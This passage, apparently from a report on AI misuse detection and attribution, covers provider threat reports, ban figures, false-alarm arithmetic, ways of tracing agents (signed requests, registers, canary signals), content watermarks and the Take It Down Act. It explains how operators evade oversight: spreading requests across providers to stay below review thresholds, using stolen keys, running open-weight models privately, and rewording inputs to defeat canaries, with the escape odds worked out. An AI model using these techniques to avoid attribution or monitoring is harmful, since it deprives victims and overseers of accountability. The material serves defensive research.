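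OpenAI learned about the research centre from internal reports that the Russian operators had used ChatGPT to write. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other accounts that had ChatGPT draft and polish work reports. Such reports are unreliable, however. The Russian group also asked ChatGPT to find events that the group had not been involved in but could take credit for, and OpenAI could not corroborate everything the group claimed. A provider's records are therefore good evidence of what an operator asked for, but weaker evidence of what happened afterwards.

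Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of harm, from fraud to weapons development, between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable and novel it found and are not typical misuse. They are useful for learning what determined operators attempt, but not for estimating how common each kind of harm is.

Google can see beyond its own model's records because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's work as well as on Gemini, so it can include attackers who used someone else's model. Google's latest report came out in November 2026, but the announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, gives no number of accounts.

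Calculating how quickly a provider detects misuse requires the dates of the first harmful request, the first alarm and the ban. The published cases give only part of this information. Anthropic found that an attacker had used one stolen API key, the code that lets a customer's software reach the model, for about three weeks to attack further organisations. The Iranian articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, but those dates don't show when OpenAI could first have noticed the accounts.

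Some attacks finish before a human could review them. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. A provider that reviewed its alarms once a day might identify the attacker without preventing any of the theft. In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that by November, Google was describing systems that work out which flaw a software update fixed and build an attack on it without human involvement.

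### Warnings between companies

Companies can shorten these delays by warning one another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, where a scam's messages may be visible even if its preparation is not. OpenAI then passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic also shares intelligence with both when it considers this appropriate.

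In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a more formal agreement to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. Outsiders would need to know how many warnings companies send, how many lead to action and how many are wrong to judge how well such sharing works. A wrong warning can do more damage than a single provider's mistake, because several companies may cut off the same innocent customer.

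### Why the totals give no detection rate

Anthropic (2025) publishes the number of accounts it bans, which looks like a measure of how much misuse it catches.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

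The table shows how many accounts Anthropic banned but not how many harmful accounts exist, and calculating a detection rate requires both numbers. Bans more than doubled in the second half of 2025, but like incident counts, they can rise without an increase in harm, for example because detectors improve or rules become stricter. One operator can also be behind thousands of banned accounts, so the number of accounts doesn't reliably indicate the number of people.

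The table also does not show how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned about one ban in 850 in the second half of 2025, but most banned users never appealed. Some were probably innocent and switched to another provider.

Anthropic reported in its IPO filing that customers it identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33 billion, so these customers paid roughly $1.7–2.3 billion.

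Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* reports that Anthropic may have earned up to $2.3 billion from customers who broke its rules on access to Claude. The violations include reselling access and using Claude from unsupported countries, so much of that money probably came from people who were no danger to anyone. The figure leaves out violators whom Anthropic never identified. Providers have a financial incentive to delay blocking violators, because they collect payments until they block a customer, and Anthropic warned investors that tighter enforcement could slow its growth.

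A provider could also estimate its detection rate by running realistic harmful sessions of its own and counting how many its staff find, though this measures detection only for the kinds of misuse the testers think of. It could have reviewers read a random sample of unflagged accounts, but if one user in 100,000 is dangerous, they would have to read 100,000 accounts to expect to find one dangerous user.

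Epidemiologists often estimate hidden cases by comparing two lists. Suppose a provider's classifiers find 600 scam accounts, outside leads identify 200, and 50 appear on both lists. The classifiers caught 25% of the accounts found through outside leads. If that share holds for all scam accounts, there are about 2,400. But if both methods mainly catch careless operators, 25% overstates the share the classifiers catch, and the estimate of 2,400 is too low.

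### A million false alarms

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a provider has 1 billion users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. Its detector flags 90% of dangerous users and 0.1% of everyone else. A second check, independent of the first, examines everyone flagged. It correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly identifies 1% of the others as dangerous.

| | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Positive predictive value |
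|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | – |
| Flagged by the first check | 9,000 | about 1 million | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | 8,100 | about 10,000 | 45% |

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, the first check alone creates about 168,000 hours of work, a year's work for more than 90 people. With the second check added, two people could handle the reviews, but the system would miss another 900 dangerous users, for a total of 1,900.

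The same result follows from the odds that a user is dangerous. These start at 1 to 99,999, and each check multiplies them by its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate:

(1 ÷ 99,999) × (0.9 ÷ 0.001) × (0.9 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.81

Odds of 0.81 to 1 are a probability of 45%. For 95% of the alarms to be correct, the odds would have to be 19 to 1, so the provider would need a third independent check that multiplied the odds by more than 23.

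In practice, checks are rarely independent, because the harmless users whom the first check flags tend to be people whose conversations resemble harmful ones, such as crime novelists, security testers and students of toxicology. A second model that reads the same text will often make the same mistake, and a human reviewer who sees a high score before reading the conversation may make it too.

If the second check wrongly confirms 30% of these harmless users instead of 1%, about 300,000 false alarms remain and the positive predictive value drops from 45% to 2.6%. The second check may also confirm more than 90% of the 9,000 dangerous users flagged by the first, since those are the more blatant ones. Even if it confirmed all of them, only 2.9% of the alarms would be correct.

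A check is more useful when it relies on different evidence, such as payment records, a victim's complaint or a lead from a messaging company. Another provider's suspicion counts as separate evidence only if it did not come from the first provider's warning.

The number of people wrongly flagged also depends on whether the 0.1% false-alarm rate applies to each user or each conversation. If it applies to each conversation, a harmless user with 100 conversations has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that the errors are independent. Across a billion such users, about 95 million would be wrongly flagged. False alarms accumulate in the same way if the provider scores each step of an agent that takes hundreds of steps in one session. A detector for accounts therefore has to weigh the whole pattern of use rather than flag anyone with a single alarm.

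### What the records leave out

Operators often divide their work among several models. Help Net Security describes a China-linked espionage group that used one tool to query Claude, Gemini or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company increasingly found operators combining models, including a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The operators of the fake Israeli think tank that OpenAI blocked in August 2026 used ChatGPT for posts promoting the think tank's website, but not for the website's articles.

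Each provider then sees only part of the work, and that part may look harmless. Suppose each provider investigates an account after five suspicious requests, and a project needs twelve. An operator who spreads them evenly over three providers makes four at each and avoids investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes more generally that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Pooling records would solve this but would also give several companies access to the conversations of people who had dealt with only one.

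If a customer is exempt from data retention, the provider may still be able to run classifiers while a request is passing through, but it cannot reread the conversation when a lead arrives a month later. Anthropic also excluded organisations with such exemptions from Clio. These customers are often large businesses with good reasons for secrecy, such as hospitals and banks, which lowers the risk, but attackers steal credentials from businesses too. Google found one server that held more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys, some of them for AI services. If a thief used an exempt customer's key, the provider would have billing totals and a trusted name on the account, but no conversations to read.

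A provider has no records when someone runs an open-weight model privately. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* describes a China-linked group that broke into North American research institutions and set up open-weight models in their cloud accounts to avoid the restrictions on commercial services. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports an April 2026 case in which an attacker ran AI workloads on hijacked cloud accounts at the victim's expense. No AI company could have detected that use in its own logs, but the victim might have noticed it on the cloud bill.

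## Tracing an AI agent to the account behind it

When an AI agent harms someone, the victim can see what it did and the provider usually has a record of the session, but nothing connects the two. Suppose an agent overloads a small company's website. The company has the times and network addresses of the requests, but can't tell from them which model or account was behind the attack. The provider has the account on record, but a huge number of sessions were running at the time, and a complaint about an overloaded website gives its staff little to search for. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the problem of agent attribution.

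In the Hugging Face attack, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies connected their separate investigations. Investigators can already trace a single agent by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues see volume as the obstacle, because each case needs a separate inquiry across several organisations and agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

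Investigators could trace an agent to its account in three main ways. The agent could carry an identifier that others can read. A register could list agents and the people answerable for them. Or an investigator could show the agent a distinctive signal and ask providers which account's records contain it, which works even if the agent has no identifier.

### Identifiers that travel with the agent

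*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's continuous session. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history. The identifier would come with information such as the company running the system, its safety tests, earlier incidents, and any other instances this one had started.

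Existing identifiers are too coarse for tracing agents. Two sessions on one user account can behave differently if an attacker hijacks one of them. An access key identifies a customer to one service but not to the next one the agent visits. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that access keys and network addresses could still help investigators, although an address may not reliably identify an instance of an agent.

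An identifier is useful only if the recipient can check it. An attacker could alter a genuine identifier in transit, forge one in someone else's name, or copy a genuine one onto a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents tampering in transit. Digital signatures expose forged identifiers, because the issuer signs with a key it keeps secret and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Copying is harder to stop because the issuer has to tie the identifier to what that particular agent sends.

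Chan and colleagues propose showing different people different parts of the record. A shop might learn that an agent had passed a safety test, while only a government authority could learn the user's name. They recommend limited trials in areas where agents can do a lot of damage, such as payments. They would still let agents without identifiers use services, perhaps at a slower rate. This protects legitimate users who don't want an identifier, but it also lets fraudsters leave it off.

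Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that no central office could issue identifiers to agents that are copied and deleted at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another. In their scheme, each agent's controller creates a decentralised identifier from a pair of cryptographic keys and records it on a shared ledger such as a blockchain. The scheme adds a fingerprint of the model's code, a check that the agent behaves as that model should, and a signed, time-limited authorisation from a human.

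Tracing is most likely to fail at identifying the human owner. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers, and they allow the owner to use a decentralised identifier too. If the owner did so, the signatures would prove that the holder of a certain key had authorised the agent, but an investigator would still need someone who had checked the key holder's name.

### Signed web requests

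Signed web requests are already in use. Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their network address, which several services may share, and by the name a visitor gives for itself, which anyone can copy. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a replacement called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the technical rules, which work as follows:

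1. The bot's owner publishes a public key at a standard web address.
2. The bot signs each request. The signature covers the site or page it is asking for, the times when the signature was created and expires, and a label for the key.
3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature. A signature that someone copies will not work for a different site, and soon stops working altogether.

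Cloudflare, which protects and delivers traffic for other companies' websites, accepts these signatures in its programme for verified bots. Crawlbase (2026), a web-crawling company, says this began on 1 July 2025. It also says that in August 2026 companies were checking signatures in live traffic while the protocol was still a draft by two individuals. By 1 September, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, had adopted the draft, but it is not yet a standard.

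A signature proves who holds the key, but someone else may be directing the agent. Cloudflare points out that many agents act for end users through remote browsing services. A website can use the signature to identify the browsing service, but then needs the service's records to identify the customer. The IETF's *AID-1* (2026), a proposal still in progress, also warns that keys and model names do not by themselves establish that anyone delegated authority to an agent.

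A signature saves time because it at least tells the victim which company to ask. But Cloudflare describes the demand for signatures as coming from "well-intentioned bot owners" who want websites to recognise them. Signatures therefore make only honest agents easier to trace, unless websites begin to turn unsigned agents away.

### Registers of agents and their owners

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because an agent in the group had used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision or on whose behalf.

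Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying AI agents for legal purposes. "Thin" identity ties an agent's action to a human, so that a court can ask whether that person was at fault. "Thick" identity separates agents into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They think the law needs both, because even an owner who takes reasonable care can't supervise everything an agent does.

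Their solution to both is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. A national register would record each A-corp, its owners and its public keys. The agent in charge would hold a master key and use it to issue limited tokens to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. A bank or shop would check an agent's token against the register before dealing with the agent. After an incident, investigators could follow the signed record from the token to the master key, then to the A-corp and its owners.

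Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary registration to fail, for four reasons. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand. Some agents will present false credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer agents that nobody can trace. Others would rather not check, because checking costs money and not knowing protects them from blame. The proposed law would therefore make registration mandatory for agents that take significant actions and require businesses to verify those agents. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

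The owner's name would normally stay hidden from the other party, as a bank can withhold a cardholder's identity until legal process compels disclosure. But according to the article, A-corps also publicly tie actions to known humans, so it is unclear how much of the register the public could read. This matters a lot to an owner with good reason to stay anonymous.

Thick identity depends on a prediction about incentives. Agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so those running an A-corp will probably share control only with agents that have similar goals, and badly run A-corps will probably go bankrupt. Ordinary companies behave a little like this, but the prediction holds only if agents change course when they stand to lose assets. Owners could also limit their losses by putting very little money into an A-corp, since liability would normally stop at their stake. Arbel and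 colleagues answer that courts could hold owners personally liable in such cases. Tracing needs only the register and the signed tokens, which would work equally well for an ordinary company.

Simpler proposals need no new kind of company. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes listing each agent with a permanent identifier and a named human owner who is accountable for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish agents built on the same model, along with a log of every message and task the agents pass to one another. Other registers have different purposes. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes registration as a way for agents to find partners, and a directory built for that would not necessarily record who owns them. *AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI systems that write scientific papers; databases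 may currently list these systems as human authors.

### Placing a signal for the provider to find

Chocron and colleagues require nothing of the agent or its operator. Their method uses a canary, a distinctive signal that an investigator places where the agent will read it. Because the agent sends what it reads to the model, the signal ends up in the provider's records next to an account name. The method has four steps:

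1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority works out what the agent reads and puts a canary there. If the agent is talking to someone, the canary can go in the next reply. If it cannot be contacted, the authority has to guess which page or file it will visit next.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the canary. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
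3. Each provider searches the text that went into its models during that window and ranks the sessions that match.
4. The provider reviews the matching accounts. It can warn, slow or suspend an account itself, or return the candidates to the authority for investigation.

A wrong guess about where the agent will go leaves the canary unread, so the trace fails without accusing anyone.

The simplest canary is an exact piece of text, such as an invented reference number in a customer-service message. Any passage works if it is long enough to be unique within the window, so a fraud victim's own earlier messages might work if the provider still has them. In the dating fraud, a customer's long message to a persona would have appeared word for word in some provider's records, unless the studio's software had altered it first.

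Exact text is easy to lose. Transcription software can mishear a reference number in a phone call, and an agent that summarises a web page may leave it out. A dishonest operator can also reword everything the agent reads before it reaches the provider. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use meaning-based canaries, made from properties such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page, because these properties usually survive rewording.

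Thousands of callers are angry at any moment, so a single property can't identify one caller. The authority therefore secretly picks a combination of properties. In the conversation tests, it chose from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 combinations of five. The provider counts a session as a match if it finds at least a set number of the chosen properties, such as three of the five.

The operator may know the whole list but not which properties the authority selected. If the authority uses k properties and the provider requires m of them, the operator has to remove at least k − m + 1 to escape. With five properties and a threshold of three, the operator has to remove three. An operator who perfectly removed a random half of the list would escape 50% of the time. With nine properties and a threshold of four, the same operator would escape only 21% of the time. To be certain of escaping at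 a threshold of three, the operator would have to remove 28 of the 30 properties on the list, which might also remove much of what the agent needs to do its job.

### How well canaries worked in tests

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries in artificial chat conversations, on real web pages, and on an agent attempting 15 web-security exercises. Without interference, the provider's search recovered every reference code placed in a conversation or security exercise. On web pages, the main risk was losing the code before it reached the model. Simple page-reading software kept nearly all the best-placed codes, and those codes still got through more than 60% of the time when another language model extracted the page's content first.

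The table gives results for meaning-based canaries with five properties. The provider required four matches for web pages and security exercises, and three for conversations.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewording by an operator who knows the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
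| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Security exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording had little effect, but an operator who knew the list could hide most conversations. Web pages were harder to hide because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text. Fraud victims meet agents in conversations, so the 19.2% figure for conversations is the most worrying in the table. Using nine properties with a threshold of four raised it to 47%.

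The protection depends on evasion putting the operator at a disadvantage, and the evidence for that is mixed. In conversations with nine properties, targeted rewriting removed 28% of names and 27% of numbers. In the security exercises with six properties, it cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. With five properties, however, the success rate rose slightly after the rewriting, from 21% to 25%, in a sample of only 28 sessions. The researchers acknowledge that these results come from different settings, and they do not estimate the disadvantage to the operator from the evasion shown in the table.

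An operator could also discard any message that might contain a canary. In one test, this eliminated 84% of ordinary conversations. That would be impractical for a fraudster, because most of those conversations would be replies from potential victims.

Some detection rates may be overestimates. The marked web pages and security sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more to analyze. A small language model wrote all the conversations, and real people may write less tidily. The false-match rate for the security exercises comes from only 150 sessions.

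### Finding one session among many

As with misuse detectors, even a low false-match rate produces mostly false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose 100,000 sessions are active in the window and one belongs to the agent. At a false-match rate of 1.5%, the search would probably find that session, along with about 1,500 unrelated ones. With nine properties and a threshold of six, the false-match rate in the conversation tests fell to 0.20%. At that rate, the search would still flag about 200 unrelated sessions, and it would miss the agent 21% of the time.

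The authority could repeat the search with new canaries. If the errors were independent, three searches at the 1.5% rate would leave an average of 0.3 innocent accounts that matched every time, and all three would find the agent about 90% of the time. But errors may well repeat, since a busy account with many long and varied conversations could match by chance each time. Repeating the search also works only if the agent keeps reading what the authority writes and stays on the same account.

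Searching for exact text avoids most of this, because a long random code almost never appears by coincidence. It is also fast. Chocron and colleagues timed exact-text searches through collections of 2,000 to 13,000 documents. Search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, and searching the text as the chunks that models process was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter. A provider could split the work across machines and search only the chosen window. These results are encouraging, but the collections were tiny by a large provider's standards.

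Searching for meaning-based canaries takes more work, because a classifier has to score every session in the window. The provider must also briefly store either the text or the model's internal activity. For customers exempt from data retention, the provider would have to run the search while processing their requests.

### Four cases that test the methods

| Case | Identifier or signature | Register | Canary |
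|---|---|---|---|
| Careless operator | Works if the agent carries one | Works if the agent is listed | Works while the agent can be reached |
| Criminal using a stolen account | Points to the account's owner | Points to the account's owner | Finds the stolen account |
| Agent that hires other agents | Works if every agent records who hired it | Works if every token is on record | Finds the agent that read the signal |
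| Privately run open-weight model | The operator can leave it off | The operator can stay unlisted | No provider has a record |

Careless operators are the easiest to trace. Someone whose price-checking agent floods a website by mistake has no reason to remove an identifier or filter out canaries. They may never have set up an identifier or registered the agent, but an exact-text canary is enough to trace it anyway, and they will probably be glad to be told about the problem.

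All three methods can lead to an innocent account holder when a criminal uses a stolen account. The signature is valid because the thief has the real key, and the register correctly lists a business that knows nothing about the agent. A canary trace ends at the same business. It would be a mistake to treat the account holder as the culprit, but identifying the account is still useful because the provider can cancel the stolen key, stop the agent and look for the thief in its login records. Resellers cause a similar problem, as they did in the dating fraud.

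When one agent hires another, the owner of the agent that did the harm may not have known what the job was for. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that when agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and becomes hard to assign clearly. Linked identifiers or signed tokens would show an investigator which agent instructed which, but only if every agent in the chain used them.

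A canary identifies the account whose agent read the signal, which is probably the hired agent's account. If the hirer used the same account, the provider may find both at once. Otherwise, the investigator has to start again from the hired agent's instructions. If the hired agent returns the marked text with its results, the same canary may show up in the hirer's records too. This shortcut would be useful, but Chocron and colleagues did not test it.

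All three methods fail against an operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware and does not want to be found. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their method. If a company hosts the open-weight model, a canary can still work, because that company has accounts and may have records. A mandatory register would limit what an unlisted agent could do, since banks and shops would refuse to deal with it, but it would not help someone the agent phones at home. If the operator rents the hardware, the cloud company's customer checks may offer another lead.

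The three methods partly compensate for one another's weaknesses. Signatures and registers make routine cases quick, but they rely on the operator's cooperation. Canaries don't, so they can find a hosted agent whose operator uses neither of the other methods. For this reason, a provider should try canaries first, beginning with exact text.

### Who may ask, and what happens after a wrong match

In Chocron and colleagues' proposal, requests to search a provider's records would come from an authority that already has a relationship with the provider, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an internet infrastructure company. Victims could not search the records themselves. The provider would confirm who was asking and why, limit the number of requests, and log each one for later audit.

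These limits matter because the method can identify people who have done nothing wrong. An official could put a canary in a document that only a certain anonymous critic was likely to read, then ask which account's AI assistant had summarised it. A provider that treated every request from an official as legitimate would help the official identify the critic.

The provider runs the search itself, so the authority does not see unrelated conversations. Often the authority does not need the customer's name either. For example, if an agent is flooding a website, the provider can stop the session, warn the customer and tell the authority it has done so. For a criminal investigation, the authority could use legal process to get the customer's details.

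A match shows only that an account's model received the canary. Suppose the authority writes a marked reply to a suspected scammer on a victim's behalf, and the victim pastes the conversation into a chatbot to ask whether it looks like fraud. The victim's account would then contain the canary, at roughly the right time. The account running a search engine's agent would also match if the agent read a marked public page. Even a perfect exact-text search would return these accounts.

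The provider can catch many such errors by checking the model's output. If the scammer answered the marked message with a request for gift cards, the right session should contain that request, or something close to it, at about the same time. The victim's session would contain advice about fraud. Because the search looks only at the model's input, checking the output can rule out accounts that matched by coincidence. Sending a fresh canary only to the agent provides another check.

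Chocron and colleagues call for review before anyone acts on a match, and for stricter thresholds where a mistake would do more damage. But the provider keeps the request secret from the operator, so an innocent customer may not know there is anything to dispute. If the agent keeps running after the provider suspends an account, the match was probably wrong, or the operator had a second account. Without waiting for a suspension, auditors could run harmless agents on accounts they control, request traces and count how often the provider names someone else.

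## Tracing AI-made content and copies of models

A search of a provider's records can find a running agent, but not a faked photograph passed between people or a model file on someone's own computer, because neither sends anything back to a provider. To trace an image, investigators need a mark in it or a record attached to it. To trace a model, they can compare its parameters with those of known models. Governments have also begun to track the chips that run the largest models.

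### Watermarks, signed records and hashes

A statistical watermark is a faint pattern that a company builds into everything its generator produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual forms: a slight bias in word choice for text, a pattern across the pixels for images, and a pattern in the sound wave for audio.

One common way to watermark text is to use a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves before each word, and have the model slightly favour the green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green words. Ordinary text is about half green, so the chance of finding at least 140 green words out of 200 is roughly one in a hundred million. In a 20-word message, the same share is 14 green words, and at least that many appear by chance about 6% of the time. Short messages are therefore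 hard to mark reliably, as is text that leaves the model little choice of words, such as a list of capital cities. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that images, audio and video are easier to watermark because they leave more room for variation.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image watermark that Google uses. One neural network adds the watermark to a finished image, and another detects it and reads a short hidden code. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way by October 2025. The method works with any image generator, so other companies can adopt it.

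A watermark shows that content came from a generator that uses it, but not which customer made the content, unless the hidden code includes that information. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding the customer's identity in the code so that investigators could trace a harmful image to a user. The same code would also identify someone who had made a lawful but embarrassing picture of a politician.

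A signed provenance record accompanies the file and is not part of the picture itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the record lists signed statements about where the file came from, how people edited it and whether AI was involved. The software that creates the record also computes a digest of the file and signs it along with the statements. Anyone can repeat the computation later, and the check fails if the picture or the statements have changed.

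A valid record proves that the holder of a certain key made the statements in it about that exact file. It does not prove that the picture is truthful, since a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) makes this distinction between a file's history and its authenticity. The record is also easily lost, because many platforms re-encode files on upload and drop any attached data.

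Hash matching needs no cooperation from the company that made the generator. Software reduces an image to a short string of bits, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images already on a list. An exact hash changes completely if one pixel changes, but a perceptual hash records the broad pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy gets nearly the same hash. Meta's PDQ produces a perceptual hash of 256 bits. Two unrelated images differ in about half of them, and 31 or fewer differences usually count as a match.

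| Method | What a match shows | What it means if there is no match |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The content came from a generator that uses this mark | Little: the generator may not use the mark, or the mark may be lost |
| Signed record | The holder of a key made these statements about this file | Little: most files never had a record, and many lose it |
| Hash matching | The image is the same as, or very similar to, one on the list | Nobody has listed the image, or it has changed too much |

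In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend combining the first two methods. The watermark would carry a number that points to a stored copy of the signed record, so people could recover the record if a platform removed it. They consider perceptual hashes too unreliable to establish where an image came from, and expensive to use at scale. Those objections matter less when a platform only compares uploads with a list of images that victims have reported.

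Young and colleagues also warn that someone could tamper with an image's marks to make a real photograph look synthetic or a synthetic one look real. A false "AI-generated" label could discredit genuine evidence of a crime. They recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to forensic investigators.

### How often the marks survive and appear

Gowal and colleagues tested the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners. They measured how accurately the detector read each bit of the code hidden in an image, where guessing would score 50%. The detector read unaltered images perfectly, averaged 99.6% across ordinary changes such as compression and colour adjustment, and averaged 89.5% under the harshest combinations. Seven competing methods averaged between 79% and 91%, but their codes had different lengths, so the comparison is rough.

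These results come from the developer and are not detection rates. Small error rates per bit also add up over a whole code. If a code had 64 bits and errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy per bit would recover the whole code only 77% of the time. A company can reduce this problem by repeating information within the code, but the code then holds less distinct information.

Independent audits have mostly tested whether social networks detect the marks. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran two such tests, in October 2025 and March 2026. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, run in September 2026 with files from ten popular generators.

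| Audit | Uploads | Share the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall |
| March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, posted to five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% overall, from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

Labelling probably improved. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram did better in its second audit than in its first. But Instagram's apparent rise from 14% to 82% comes from comparing two different tests, and the later one used only 17 files on that platform. Recognition also depends on the combination of generator and platform. In March, YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. In September, YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and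 colleagues uploaded.

Platforms are now more of a weak point in tracing AI-made content than the generators are. *AI Watermarking* (2026) names only Google, Meta and Amazon as users of invisible watermarks in September 2025. A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues also found Google's watermark in files from OpenAI and the video company Runway, and 15 of their 17 test files carried some machine-readable signal. They then uploaded the files to platforms, downloaded those they could, and checked again. The platforms had removed most of the signals, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise their own. This is what one would expect if watermarks survive re-encoding and attached records don't.

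Test uploads overstate how well labelling works, because the testers don't remove the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also examined 500 real posts. They found 43 deepfakes among posts on subjects such as war and elections, and platforms had labelled only 14 of these (33%). With so few cases, the true share could be from about 20% to 48%. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

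### One intimate deepfake

Labels do little to help someone whose face appears in a fake nude photograph, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. She needs platforms to remove it and prevent it from being reposted. Rising counts of such deepfakes are hard to interpret, as the incident databases show, but the United States now has a clear procedure for removing them.

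The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of a person without their consent if doing so causes harm or is meant to. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains that the act covers a "digital forgery" if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real picture. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to run a service for removing these images.

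Suppose a woman finds such a picture of herself on a social network. She or someone acting for her can send the platform a written request to remove it. According to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), the request must contain a signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and her contact details. She does not need an account on the platform or proof that AI made the picture.

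The platform then has until nine on Wednesday morning to take the picture down. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies within the same 48 hours, so she doesn't have to report each one. The platform can find those copies with an exact hash. Cropping or resizing a copy changes its exact hash, so the platform needs a perceptual hash to catch it, and the act doesn't clearly require that.

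The act does not require the platform to warn other companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, only asks platforms to consider doing so. National Law Review's *What Platforms Need to Know About Compliance* (2026) reports that the FTC advises platforms to use hashing to block the picture from returning, and to share the hash with StopNCII, a service for adults, or with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children if the victim is a minor. StopNCII also lets a victim create the hash on her own phone, so the picture never leaves it. Participating companies compare uploads with the shared hashes and can stop a copy before anyone sees it.

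If the platform has done nothing by Wednesday, the woman can report it on a website described in the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The platform can be fined up to $53,088 per violation. But if people view the picture 1,000 times an hour, it can get 48,000 views before a platform that obeys the law removes it at the 48-hour deadline. A shared hash could prevent further views elsewhere, but only on sites that check the list.

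Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* notes that the act excludes email and broadband providers from the duty. The operator of a website run from a country that ignores American fines may ignore the request.

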